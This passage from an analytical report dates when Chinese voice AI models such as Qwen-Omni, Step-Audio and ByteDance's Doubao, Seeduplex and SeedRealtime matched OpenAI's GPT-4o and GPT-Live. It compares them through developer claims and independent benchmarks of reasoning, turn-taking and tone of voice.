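| Milestone | First model to reach it | Date | After the announcement (13 May 2024) | After the public voice release (24 September 2024) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech-to-speech model | GLM-4-Voice | by December 2024 | at most 7 to 8 months | at most 2 to 3 months |
| Understanding sounds (MMAU) | Qwen2.5-Omni | March 2025 | about 10 months | about 6 months |
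| Spoken conversation in Chinese | Step-Audio 2 | July 2025 | about 14 months | 9 to 10 months |
| Answers to spoken questions (VoiceBench) | Qwen3-Omni, thinking version | September 2025 | about 16 months | about 12 months |
| Spoken conversation in English, advanced | none of these | – | more than 16 months | more than 12 months |

Step-Audio isn't in the table because GLM-4-Voice came first and StepFun published no comparison with GPT-4o. Step-Audio came out about nine months after OpenAI announced GPT-4o and five months after OpenAI released GPT-4o's voice mode to the public.

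The date for GLM-4-Voice is that of its paper. The weights may have been available earlier, which would make the lag shorter.

The July 2025 date for Step-Audio 2, by contrast, may understate the lag, because it is the date of a technical report rather than a release. StepFun later listed the model as open source, but if users had to wait for the weights, the lag was longer than 14 months.

All the matches in the table are developers' claims. None of the tests measures how well a model handles pauses, interruptions or people talking over each other. URO-Bench uses spoken answers, but StepFun transcribed them and had a text model grade most of the results, so a badly timed reply would lose no points.

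### What later models changed

Qwen3-Omni answered faster and replaced Whisper's encoder with one that Alibaba had trained itself. It also uses a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network runs for each token. The Thinker has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time. The Talker no longer receives the Thinker's hidden states for text, only the words themselves and information about the sound and pictures. Alibaba argued that the words carry practically the same information as the hidden states. The change also lets a safety filter or a search tool edit the text before the Talker says it.

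Qwen3.5-Omni followed in March 2026, through an API. Its main change to speech concerns the pace of text and speech tokens. Languages differ in how many speech tokens they need for each text token, and when the two streams drift apart, the Talker skips words or mispronounces numbers. GLM-4-Voice had used a fixed pattern of 13 and 26. Qwen3.5-Omni adapts the pattern to the sentence with a simple rule:

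s / t ≤ S / T

Here s and t are the numbers of speech and text tokens so far, and S and T are the totals for the whole passage. If a passage has 20 text tokens and 60 speech tokens, S/T is 3, so after five text tokens the model may have produced at most 15 speech tokens, which keeps the speech from getting ahead of the text.

Qwen3.5-Omni was also the first Qwen-Omni model that could itself detect whether a user means to take over the conversation. The larger version takes 435 milliseconds to produce its first sound, nearly twice as long as Qwen3-Omni, and the smaller one takes 235. By this time Alibaba was comparing its voice models with Google's Gemini instead of GPT-4o. It reported a VoiceBench score of 93.1 for Qwen3.5-Omni, against 88.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

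StepFun's next model, StepAudio 2.5, changed the training more than the design. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report*, start from one network and train separate versions for speech recognition, speech synthesis and live conversation. For conversation, a reward model compares each reply with a good example and checks it against written criteria, such as staying in character and remembering what the user said earlier. StepAudio 2.5 finished 10 points ahead of the next-best system in a test where people talked to the models through a mobile app. This is closer to ordinary use than a benchmark of recorded questions, but StepFun ran the test itself.

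In September 2026, Alibaba turned its omni-modal line towards longer tasks such as editing videos and writing up meetings. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) describes a model that can take in up to a million tokens at once and has an extra encoder for judging the direction and distance of a sound. Alibaba also released free software for building live assistants around it. The model made no progress on answering spoken questions, scoring 91.6 on VoiceBench, slightly below the 92.9 that Alibaba measured for Qwen3.5-Omni in the same comparison. But on Audio MultiChallenge, a harder test of spoken conversations with several turns, the score rose from 57.6 to 71.5.

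Alibaba now also releases live speech models under the name Qwen-Audio. Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime came out in July 2026, the same month that GPT-Live made ChatGPT full-duplex. Alibaba released Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live, which is also full-duplex, on 30 November 2026, four to five months after GPT-Live.

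## Dating Doubao's real-time voice against ChatGPT's

On 20 January 2025, ByteDance gave users of its assistant Doubao a speech-to-speech voice mode. That was 252 days after OpenAI announced GPT-4o and 118 days after it began releasing GPT-4o's voice to all Plus and Team subscribers. ByteDance also published a user test in which its new voice beat GPT-4o's, roughly six months before StepFun reported a similar result for Step-Audio 2. In April 2026, ByteDance made Doubao's voice full-duplex, 90 days before OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT.

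### The January 2025 release

ByteDance Seed, ByteDance's AI research team, reports in *Doubao Realtime Voice Model Is Available Upon Release! High EQ and IQ* (2025) that everyone who updated the Doubao app to version 7.2.0 got the new voice mode. Pandaily also reports in *The Doubao App Has Been Updated with Realtime Voice Call Feature* that all users had access. The release date is therefore more certain than most of the dates for StepFun's and Alibaba's voice models, some of which are based on technical reports.

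The model takes in speech and generates speech itself, instead of using the usual cascade of separate models. ByteDance first trained it on sequences that mix speech and text, so that the model can turn either into the other. The company then used selected and synthetic conversations, along with reinforcement learning, to make the model sound expressive without giving worse answers. The model can sing, play several characters in a story and look things up on the web. It also learned some accents and dialects that ByteDance hadn't specifically trained it on.

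ByteDance Seed's *Doubao Realtime Voice Model* (2025) gives a delay of about 700 milliseconds for the "naked model", which presumably leaves out the network connection and endpoint detection. If the app also waited for half a second of silence before deciding the user had finished, the reply would start after at least 1.2 seconds. OpenAI's average for GPT-4o was less than half ByteDance's figure, but the two companies may have started timing at different moments, so the numbers can't show which assistant felt faster.

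Users could interrupt Doubao, but ByteDance later classed this model as half-duplex, like GPT-4o. Doubao wasn't the first Chinese speech-to-speech model, since Zhipu's GLM-4-Voice was available to download by December 2024. But Doubao was much easier to use because users only needed to update an app, while GLM-4-Voice required a computer that could run a 9-billion-parameter model.

### ByteDance's comparison with GPT-4o

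ByteDance recruited 27 testers from ten cities, 18 women and 9 men aged 21 to 33. They rated Doubao and GPT-4o in Chinese on 270 groups of topics, which produced more than 800 data points. The ratings covered usefulness, emotional intelligence, how human the voice seemed, conversational fluency and call stability. Overall satisfaction was 4.36 out of 5 for Doubao and 3.18 for GPT-4o.

ByteDance Seed also reports that half the testers gave Doubao full marks, and that over 30% found GPT-4o "too AI" while no more than 2% said the same of Doubao. These figures are probably shares of the ratings. They can't be shares of the 27 testers, because half of 27 is 13.5 and a single tester is 3.7%.

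The gap in satisfaction is too large to be an accident of which 27 people took part. Suppose the testers' preferences for one assistant over the other varied with a standard deviation of one point. The standard error of the average gap would then be

1 / √27 ≈ 0.19 points

and the reported gap of 1.18 points would be about six times as large.

Bias is a more serious worry. All but three of the testers had used Doubao before, and most people who know an assistant's voice will recognise it, so the test could hardly have been blind. ByteDance also chose the topics. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so if the testers called GPT-4o from there, they probably needed an indirect connection. That could have lowered GPT-4o's marks for fluency and call stability for reasons unrelated to the model.

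Some of the preference was probably real. OpenAI's outside testers had heard GPT-4o speak some foreign languages with a non-native accent, and Chinese listeners might well describe a voice like that as "too AI". The test is decent evidence that young Chinese speakers preferred talking to Doubao. It is weak evidence about reasoning and no evidence about English, which Doubao could speak even though ByteDance had not designed it for English.

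If ByteDance's result is accepted, the first match in Chinese spoken conversation came in January 2025 instead of July, the date of Step-Audio 2's report, and the lag from GPT-4o's announcement was about eight months instead of about 14. Both dates rest on the developers' own tests, which measure different things. StepFun mostly had a text model grade transcripts, while ByteDance asked people how much they liked the conversation.

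### How Seeduplex decides when to speak

ByteDance replaced the January model with Seeduplex, a full-duplex model, on 9 April 2026. ByteDance Seed's *Introducing Seed Full-Duplex Speech LLM* (2026) describes a model that uses the user's audio together with the conversation so far to determine whether to start replying, keep listening or respond to an interruption.

If a user asks for a train to Shanghai, pauses, and then adds "Friday", Seeduplex should wait through the pause and then answer almost at once. Suppose a station loudspeaker announces a platform change while Seeduplex is listing the trains. A simple voice detector might stop the reply because the announcement is speech, but Seeduplex should continue because the announcement isn't addressed to it. If the user then asks it to wait while they find a pen, it should stop.

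ByteDance hasn't explained where in the network these choices happen. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two published designs. In Alibaba's MinMo, a small extra network reads the language model's hidden state. While the assistant is silent, this network decides whether to reply or keep waiting. While the assistant is speaking, it decides whether the user's voice is an interruption or just an "uh-huh". Covo-Audio has no extra network. Its language model produces one kind of token while it is listening, another to start its turn and a third to end it, so it learns when to speak in the same way that it learns what to say.

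ByteDance reports these changes from the half-duplex version of Doubao:

| Measure | Change with Seeduplex |
| --- | --- |
| Delay after the user finishes speaking | about 250 milliseconds shorter |
| Replies that start before the user has finished, in complex scenarios | 40% fewer |
| Delay in reacting to an interruption | about 300 milliseconds shorter |
| Responses to speech or noise not meant for the assistant | half as many |
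| Replies wrongly broken off because of background sound | half as many |
| Listeners' rating of conversational fluency | 12% higher |
| Satisfaction with calls in the app | 8.34 percentage points higher |

The first two rows are more impressive together than apart. A system that relies on silence alone can normally improve one only at the expense of the other. Seeduplex reduced both the delay and the number of premature replies, which suggests that it really does use more than silence to decide. (ByteDance may have measured the two in different conversations, so this isn't certain.)

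Most of the other figures are hard to interpret because ByteDance gave only relative changes. If the old model cut in on 20 of every 100 hesitations, a 40% reduction leaves 12, which would still be annoying. If it cut in on 2, few users would notice the difference. The 250 milliseconds also can't simply be subtracted from the 700 reported for the January model, since endpoint delay includes the time spent deciding that the user has finished.

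The satisfaction figure comes from large-scale A/B testing, in which some users of the app get the new version and others the old one. It is the best evidence here that people preferred Seeduplex to its predecessor, because the test used ordinary calls. ByteDance's comparisons with other companies' apps are less useful, because it identified the rivals only by letters. In a separate comparison with human conversations, Seeduplex responded to interruptions slightly better than people did on average, but ByteDance acknowledged that a "considerable gap" remained in overall fluency.

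### What GPT-Live added in July

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-Live to ChatGPT users worldwide on 8 July 2026. Paid plans got GPT-Live-1 by default, and the free plan got a smaller version. Like Seeduplex, GPT-Live controls its own timing. It decides many times a second whether to talk, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool.

GPT-Live can also murmur "mhmm" while the user is talking, to show that it is following. In April, ByteDance Seed listed that ability as one it had yet to add to Seeduplex. Both models are full-duplex by the usual definition, but GPT-Live imitates more of what people do when they listen.

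The bigger difference is how GPT-Live deals with hard questions. A voice model has to respond within a fraction of a second, which leaves little time to reason. GPT-Live passes difficult questions to GPT-5.5, a stronger text model:

1. When the call starts, the system opens a session with GPT-5.5 and loads the conversation's context, so that the stronger model is ready before anyone needs it.
2. The user asks for the cheapest way to reach Shanghai by Friday noon and still get a night's sleep. The voice model judges that this needs a search and hands it over.
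3. GPT-5.5 searches and compares trains. In the meantime the voice model keeps talking, perhaps asking whether the user minds changing trains.
4. The result comes back, and the voice model works it into the conversation.

Uberti and Malkani, two of the OpenAI engineers who built the system, note that the voice model can't fill the wait for a slow answer indefinitely. The method works best when the stronger model needs seconds rather than minutes to answer.

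The hand-off made a large difference in OpenAI's tests. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, gives the scores. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-Live-1 got 84.2% right at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 45.3% for Advanced Voice Mode, the GPT-4o-based voice it replaced. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, the score rose from 0.7% to 75.2%. People who talked with both for 5 to 10 minutes per conversation preferred GPT-Live-1 about three-quarters of the time.

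All of these comparisons are with OpenAI's own older product, just as most of ByteDance's are with the older Doubao. ByteDance gave no GPQA or BrowseComp score for Seeduplex in its announcement, and it described thinking and searching while listening as future work. ChatGPT was therefore probably the better choice for a difficult spoken question after July, at least in English.

Developers did not get access to GPT-Live-1 until 10 September. OpenAI reported then that the tutor made by Speak, a language-teaching company, interrupted learners almost 80% less often than with turn-based systems. That figure is hard to compare with ByteDance's 40%, because learners pause a lot when speaking a foreign language and the two companies started from different systems.

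### Whether China was first

Seeduplex came out 90 days before GPT-Live, so ByteDance beat OpenAI to full-duplex voice. ByteDance also called it the industry's pioneering large-scale deployment of the technology, which is true only with qualifications.

Companies had run full-duplex telephone systems for years. Lu and colleagues include Google Duplex, which phoned a hair salon and a restaurant in a 2018 demonstration, and later customer-call systems from Ant Group and Alibaba. These systems chained separate models and handled narrow jobs such as booking a table. Two of the three were Chinese, so they weaken ByteDance's claim more than they weaken a claim for China.

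The French laboratory Kyutai showed Moshi, a full-duplex speech model, in Paris on 3 July 2024 and put a demonstration on the web that anyone could try. This was 645 days before Seeduplex, and also before OpenAI's first small test of GPT-4o's voice. Kyutai released the trained parameters in September. Every 80 milliseconds, Moshi predicts what it and the user will each say next. If the user starts to speak, it falls silent without a separate detector. It replied in about 0.2 seconds, but its answers were poor, as its low marks in Zhipu's tests showed.

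Meta also released experimental full-duplex voice in a phone app before ByteDance brought the feature to Doubao. Meta's new AI app included a demo that users could switch on, according to *Introducing the Meta AI App* (Meta, 2025). SiliconANGLE's *Meta announces standalone AI app for personalized assistance* (2025) dates the launch to 29 April 2025, 345 days before Seeduplex. The demo worked in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It had no web access, and Meta warned of technical problems.

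Google's Gemini Live is harder to classify. The Batch lists it among GPT-Live's forerunners because it offers continuous conversation with camera and screen sharing, but a turn-based system can offer these too. According to Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, Gemini 3.8 Live, released in September 2026, uses a voice detector by default to detect when the user is speaking. If the user interrupts, the system cancels the reply and discards the rest.

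This is the workaround that lets a half-duplex model accept interruptions. Lu and colleagues class GLM-4-Voice and similar models as largely half-duplex for much the same reason. A bug report on Google's developer forum, *Gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview*, describes the weakness in an earlier version of Gemini Live. If the user was already talking when the model's turn began, the detector didn't register an interruption and the model talked over them until its turn ended. On this evidence, Gemini Live was still half-duplex in September 2026. Google released Gemini 4 Live on 2 December, and it is less clear whether that version is half-duplex.

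ByteDance can still claim that it was probably the first to make full-duplex speech the standard voice of a general assistant with a mass audience. That is an achievement, since Moshi and Meta's demo had shown the behaviour but hadn't made it good enough for general use. But the 90-day lead is in release dates, and the lead in capability could have been shorter or longer. In a post from 3 August, Uberti and Malkani describe six months of work on the system behind GPT-Live, so OpenAI must have started before Seeduplex came out. Before the launch, OpenAI also ran GPT-Live on a share of real ChatGPT calls while users heard only the old voice. ByteDance hasn't reported how long it tested Seeduplex.

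### SeedRealtime and live video

OpenAI added live video to ChatGPT on 12 December 2024. ByteDance first offered live video of any kind in Doubao 163 days later, on 24 May 2025, when it let users turn on the camera during a voice call, as Tech Edition's *ByteDance adds real-time video chat to Doubao AI* reports.

ByteDance was ahead of OpenAI on the next step, full-duplex conversation with live video. It released SeedRealtime on 5 August 2026, and Yicai Global (2026) reported that day that SeedRealtime was available in the Doubao app. GPT-Live had launched four weeks earlier without video or screen sharing, so ChatGPT users who wanted either had to go back to an older, turn-based voice mode.

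ByteDance Seed's *SeedRealtime Audio-Visual Full-Duplex LLM Released* (2026) explains why video makes it harder to time replies. Pauses in speech help a model judge when to reply, but a camera picture changes all the time, and most changes don't need a comment. SeedRealtime processes sound and pictures together in one model and continually decides whether to respond. In one of ByteDance's examples, a museum visitor asks it to mention when a particular bronze comes into view, and it speaks up when the camera passes the bronze. In another, someone pours whole coffee beans into an espresso machine's filter, and SeedRealtime tells them to grind the beans first.

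The pictures also help it understand speech. If a user asks "How do I do this?", the user's hands might show what "this" is. Mandarin has many words that sound the same, and the scene can show which one the speaker means.

Google announced a similar feature on 2 December, 119 days after SeedRealtime. Li and Crew (2026) call it proactive video in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *谷歌发布两款Gemini 4语音模型，实时翻译起播缩短至不到2秒* (2026), Gemini 4 Live can monitor a camera feed or shared screen and speak when the picture changes. Google offered the feature as a preview for developers, while ByteDance had already put its version in a consumer app. Gemini's ordinary live video is older and was available by July 2026.

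The order in which these abilities reached the public was:

| Date | Product | Full-duplex voice | Live video in the same mode | Who could use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 July 2024 | Moshi | yes | no | anyone, as a web demonstration |
| 12 December 2024 | ChatGPT, Advanced Voice Mode | no | yes | ChatGPT users, in stages |
| 29 April 2025 | Meta AI | yes | no | users in four countries, as an optional demo |
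| 24 May 2025 | Doubao, video calls | no | yes | Doubao users |
| 9 April 2026 | Doubao, Seeduplex | yes | no | all Doubao users |
| 8 July 2026 | ChatGPT, GPT-Live | yes | no | ChatGPT users worldwide, in stages |
| 5 August 2026 | Doubao, SeedRealtime | yes | yes | Doubao users |

There is less evidence for SeedRealtime's quality than for its date. Human raters found half as many problems with its conversational timing as with a cascaded system's, but ByteDance ran that test itself and didn't compare SeedRealtime with ChatGPT or Gemini Live. ByteDance also gave no response time. It selected the museum and coffee demonstrations, so they can't show how often SeedRealtime misses the bronze or interrupts someone who is making coffee correctly.

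## Checking voice claims against independent tests

Most of the evidence above that Chinese voice models matched GPT-4o comes from the developers' own tests. Outsiders have since tested several newer models from StepFun and Alibaba, and the rankings depend heavily on what they measured. In 2026, Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus ranked second of 44 models at spoken reasoning, but last of 21 systems when people talked to them and voted for the one they preferred.

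### Spoken reasoning

The 1,000 questions in Big Bench Audio fall into four groups of 250. In three of them, the model judges whether an argument is valid, whether walking directions lead back to the start, or whether someone in a chain of people accusing each other of lying is telling the truth. In the fourth, it counts things, such as the fruits in a list. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* explains that 23 synthetic voices read the questions and a language model marks the spoken answers. Questions in the first three groups have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed those and got every counting question wrong would score about 37.5%.

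StepFun's Step-Audio R1.1 Realtime led this test in spring 2026 with 97.6%, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 scored 97.1%. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live tied at 96.6% when set to reason at length before replying. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Plus isn't in that ranking, but its current score of 98.7% would have put it first.

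By mid-November, StepFun's StepAudio 3 Realtime led Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* with 99.7%, followed by Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus with 99.2%. The order at the top means little because a score of 99% has a standard error of about 0.3 points. StepAudio 3 takes 8.8 seconds on average to start answering the test questions, which would be awkward in a conversation.

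The test helps date when Chinese models matched GPT-4o. The GPT-4o voice model that OpenAI offered developers before August 2025 scored 65.6%, while the live version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni scored 56.8%. Scoring rules may explain part of that gap, because until March 2026 Artificial Analysis left out questions that a model failed to answer. Still, these figures don't support a match in September 2025, when Qwen3-Omni came out. Step-Audio R1.1 was far above GPT-4o by spring 2026, so on this test Chinese models took at most about 20 months from the public release of GPT-4o's voice to match it.

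### What people prefer in a live call

Artificial Analysis opened its Speech Agent Arena in August 2026. A paid participant gets a task, such as booking a dental check-up or asking about a swimming pool's Sunday hours, and calls two unnamed systems in turn. After both calls, the participant has to pick one.

The votes give each system an Elo rating, the kind of rating that chess players have. The gap between two ratings predicts how often people will choose system A over system B:

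share of votes for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus has a rating of 699, GPT-Realtime-2 (High) has 914 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (Minimal) has 1,046. High and Minimal refer to how much the model reasons before it speaks. The gap of 215 points between Qwen and GPT-Realtime-2 gives

1 / (1 + 10^(215/400)) ≈ 0.22

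so people would choose Qwen about 22% of the time. Against Gemini, they would choose it about 12% of the time.

Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* gives a margin of error of 40 points for Qwen and 27 for GPT-Realtime-2. With both margins combined, Qwen's share of wins against GPT-Realtime-2 is between 18% and 28%, so its low rank wasn't due to chance.

Qwen's rating had risen to 798 by mid-November, which raised its expected share against GPT-Realtime-2 to 33%. The rise is more than twice the original margin of error, so the early voters may have been unusual, or Alibaba may have improved the model. Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus still had the lowest rating of the 25 speech-to-speech entries, and Alibaba's four models were all in the bottom five.

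| Model (mid-November 2026) | Big Bench Audio (%) | Turn-taking (%) | Arena Elo | Arena tasks completed (%) | Seconds to first sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StepAudio 3 Realtime | 99.7 | 98.9 | – | – | 8.83 |
| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 99.2 | 98.4 | 798 | 77.8 | 1.54 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Plus Realtime | 98.7 | – | 843 | 62.0 | 2.64 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Flash Realtime | 59.0 | – | 832 | 29.1 | 0.79 |
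| Grok Voice 3.0 | 98.5 | 97.0 | 1,059 | 94.8 | 0.81 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 (High) | 96.6 | 95.3 | 920 | 89.8 | 1.14 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Sol, low) | 89.0 | 97.3 | 1,037 | 90.9 | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (Minimal) | 71.3 | 72.3 | 1,089 | 74.6 | 0.96 |

The turn-taking column combines scores for waiting through pauses, replying when the user has finished, handling interruptions and continuing to speak when the user says "mm-hmm". The Chinese models also lead in this column. In contrast, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (Minimal) has the lowest turn-taking score in the table and nearly the lowest reasoning score, but people rated it highest.

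Artificial Analysis found that people tended to prefer systems that replied quickly, sounded natural and produced few odd noises. Speed alone doesn't explain the ratings, since Qwen3.5 Omni Flash is the fastest model in the table but has a poor rating, while the High version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live takes about three seconds and is rated 1,062. People's preferences didn't simply follow task success either. Gemini's Minimal version completed slightly fewer tasks than Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus, and Artificial Analysis noted that a call can sound as though a booking went through when it didn't.

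There is some evidence that people dislike the voice itself. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scale AI test in which users compare unnamed models during their own conversations, in more than 60 languages. In one part, users speak but read the answers. VentureBeat's *Scale AI launches Voice Showdown, the first real-world benchmark for voice AI* (2026) gives Qwen 3 Omni a rating of 1,000 in that part, close to GPT-4o Audio's 1,019 and well above GPT Realtime's 875. Alibaba's models did much better when users read the answers instead of hearing them, although the models here are older and the users are different.

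A single overall score can hide all this. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index that averaged scores on Big Bench Audio, turn-taking and τ-Voice, a test of simulated customer-service calls. Under that formula, Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus would score 84.1 and rank fourth, based on the November scores. In August, the company added the arena ratings and then replaced turn-taking with the share of arena tasks completed. Under the new formula, Qwen scores 69.5 and ranks 15th of 22.

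### Eight things a voice model has to do in conversation

A preference vote doesn't show what went wrong in a call. In *DuplexAct* (October 2026), Dong, Tan and colleagues break conversation into eight actions and test them separately. Their benchmark has 4,691 items, slightly more than half of them from recordings of real conversations, meetings, interviews and customer-service calls. They tested 14 models, but only ten could take the four parts that need a live exchange.

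Each action has two scores. The first is how often the model does the right thing at the right moment. The second is the share of those successes after which the model carries on sensibly. For example, if a user pauses to check a calendar, the model should stay silent, and its reply should take account of what the user said after the pause.

| Action | Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime (%) | GPT-Realtime-2.1 (%) | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (%) |
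| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait while the user is still mid-turn | 89.3 / 90.5 | 99.8 / 95.7 | 98.0 / 85.4 |
| Ignore speech not meant for it | 68.5 / 79.9 | 93.5 / 73.8 | 79.0 / 81.3 |
| Take its turn on time | 41.3 / 78.6 | 27.5 / 83.0 | 38.3 / 82.2 |
| Murmur "mm-hm" while listening | 3.8 / 86.7 | 0.2 / 100.0 | 1.0 / 50.0 |
| Stop when the user interrupts | 100.0 / 98.3 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
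| Keep talking when the user isn't taking over | 72.5 / 49.6 | 57.2 / 39.3 | 70.0 / 57.3 |
| Interrupt the user when there is good reason | 2.2 / 66.7 | 8.8 / 8.6 | 1.8 / 14.3 |
| Resume after an interruption | 91.3 / 84.9 | 77.7 / 90.3 | 97.0 / 78.6 |

Multiplying the two scores gives the share of items on which a model got both stages right. For waiting, that share is about 81% for Qwen (0.893 × 0.905) and 96% for GPT-Realtime-2.1. Averaged over the eight actions, it is 48% for Qwen, 48% for GPT-Realtime-2.1 and 50% for Gemini. The Qwen model tested here is Alibaba's smaller one. It seems to manage the flow of a conversation about as well as its US rivals but is much worse at completing tasks, having finished only 29% of them in the arena.

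The three models differ more in when they speak. Qwen was better than the others at taking its turn on time but worse at keeping quiet. It also took 2.4 seconds to fall silent after an interruption, compared with 1.6 for GPT-Realtime-2.1 and 1.7 for Gemini. All three almost never murmured or interrupted, so their follow-through scores on those two actions are based on very few cases.

The models had a different problem when they were supposed to keep talking. A user who says "just the fast ones" while the model is reading out a list of trains wants it to continue with a shorter list. The models usually continued, but across all those tested, they gave a suitably shorter or simpler answer in only about 5% of the cases where they did.

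Xing, Ding and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference with 1,290 trials in English and Chinese in *DuplexAct-Bench*, a separate benchmark despite the name. When instructions given before a conversation called for silence, Qwen3.5-Omni never stayed silent, while GPT Realtime 2.1 did so 38.8% of the time and Gemini 2.5 did so 76.3% of the time. Qwen did best when the instructions told it to interrupt, succeeding 18.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% for GPT Realtime 2.1 and 8.8% for Gemini. Qwen therefore seems more likely to speak than the other two models.

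### Words and tone of voice

A speech-to-speech model can detect a caller's tone of voice without acting on it. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested this in June 2026 on GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Plus and Omni Flash.

Each system played one side of three phone calls in which the other person's words and voice pointed to opposite decisions. In the first, an emergency dispatcher calls back someone who says everything is fine while crying. In the second, a bank asks a frightened customer to confirm a transfer of $8,400. In the third, a volunteer organiser hears a sarcastic "sign me up". Each system did each call five times with the conflicting voice and five more times with a calm or sincere one.

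All four systems hung up on the crying caller and enrolled the sarcastic volunteer in every run. They approved the frightened customer's transfer in 19 of 20 runs, and the exception was a GPT Realtime 2 run. Five runs per call is few, but a system that responded wrongly in all 15 runs with an emotional voice is unlikely to respond correctly more than about 18% of the time.

The systems differed more in how well they recognized tone of voice. When asked directly whether a speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, Qwen3.5 Omni Plus distinguished the emotional recordings from the neutral ones 20 times out of 20 for each. GPT Realtime 2 and Gemini also mostly told them apart. Qwen3.5 Omni Flash mostly did not, and it labeled the sincere volunteer sarcastic every time.

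Qwen3.5 Omni Plus was also the best at identifying accents, with 35 correct answers in 75 tries. GPT Realtime 2 was right at most once in 15 tries for any speaker. Surprisingly for a Chinese model, Qwen missed the Mandarin accent all 15 times, instead naming the country the passage was about. It also judged nearly every older speaker to be a child when the script was childish.

Telling the systems not to rely on words alone helped with the bank transfer. With that instruction, GPT Realtime 2 and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus each referred the frightened customer to staff in four runs out of five, Gemini in all five and Qwen3.5 Omni Flash in two. The instruction made almost no difference with the crying caller. The US models therefore had hardly any lead over Alibaba's in acting on tone.

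### What can distort the comparison

Most of these tests are in English, including the recordings in DuplexAct and the calls in the tone-of-voice study and τ-Voice. This probably makes Chinese models look weaker than they are for most of their users. Step-Audio 2's lead over OpenAI's transcription model, for instance, was much larger in Chinese than in English. Xing and colleagues tested in both languages but combined them in their main results.

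Both the models and the tests also keep changing. In June, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-Realtime-2 (High) took 2.33 seconds to produce its first sound. By late August, the figure for a model with the same name was 1.14 seconds. Either OpenAI made the model faster or the measurement changed, so a comparison with a Chinese model would give different results in June and August. Artificial Analysis also changed the rules or the judge for Big Bench Audio in March and May.

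Network delay is a less obvious problem that can make a model look better. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-Live and six other systems by recording what a user would hear at the far end of the connection. GPT-Live passed 86% of the timing items. When the researchers used the server's own clock to remove the delay of about 1.5 seconds between OpenAI's server and the listener, the score fell to 56%.

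GPT-Live appeared to wait through 23 of 30 pauses in the middle of a user's sentence, but by its server's clock it had spoken in 28 of them. The delay before its audio reached the user hid many of these false starts. For example, if a user pauses for 1.5 seconds and GPT-Live starts to reply after 0.4 seconds, a 1.5-second delay means the sound arrives 1.9 seconds after the pause began, when the user is already talking again. On a faster connection, users would hear more of the false starts.

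Delay can also count against a model by making every reply late, so it could either help or hurt Chinese models' results. He and colleagues did not test any Chinese company's hosted system, and could measure the delay only for GPT-Live. If a tester in the United States calls a server in Asia, the delay may make Qwen seem both slower to answer and less likely to interrupt during pauses.

### Where Doubao appears

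None of these tests of live conversation includes Doubao's voice. The only substantial outside test of it is *SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), from Nanjing University and the electronics company Xiaomi. It tests whether a model can speak in a requested style, change style partway through a sentence and respond suitably to a speaker's mood. Google's Gemini 3 Pro compared pairs of spoken answers and chose the better one.

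| Model | Chinese score | English score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubao Realtime Voice | 70.8 | 31.4 |
| GPT Audio | 39.1 | 49.4 |
| Gemini Audio | 28.2 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 22.6 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Realtime | 14.3 | 15.5 |

In Chinese, the judge compared every other model with Doubao, so GPT Audio's 39.1 means it won about 39% of its comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. In English, the baseline was Gemini Audio instead, so only the ranks can be compared across the two columns. Doubao falls from first in Chinese to third in English. The judge may have favoured Gemini Audio, which comes from the same company as the judge.

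Doubao's first place supports ByteDance's finding that Chinese listeners preferred Doubao's voice to GPT-4o's. Its lead was smaller in responding to a speaker's mood in Chinese, the skill that matters most in conversation. Qwen3-Omni-Realtime won 49% of its comparisons with Doubao on that task, so the two were about equal.

Tian, Xia and colleagues (2026) also include a Doubao speech model among the systems they compare in *Interactive TTS*. They work for Alibaba, which competes with ByteDance, and their tests concern speaking style too.

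The only results for Seeduplex, Doubao's full-duplex model, are ByteDance's own. This is a large gap in the evidence, because the Doubao app has hundreds of millions of users, according to ByteDance Seed. Most outside testers connect to models through an API, which makes it harder for them to test a model that people mainly use in a phone app.

Nobody outside the companies has measured whether Seeduplex or GPT-Live interrupts less often when a user pauses, or whether Seeduplex's replies are as accurate as those of the Alibaba and StepFun models at the top of Big Bench Audio. Testing this would require trials in both Chinese and English, with a correction for the delay on each connection. The tests would also have to be finished quickly, since ByteDance had added SeedRealtime to the app by August.

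## Comparing the vision and voice lags with the text lag

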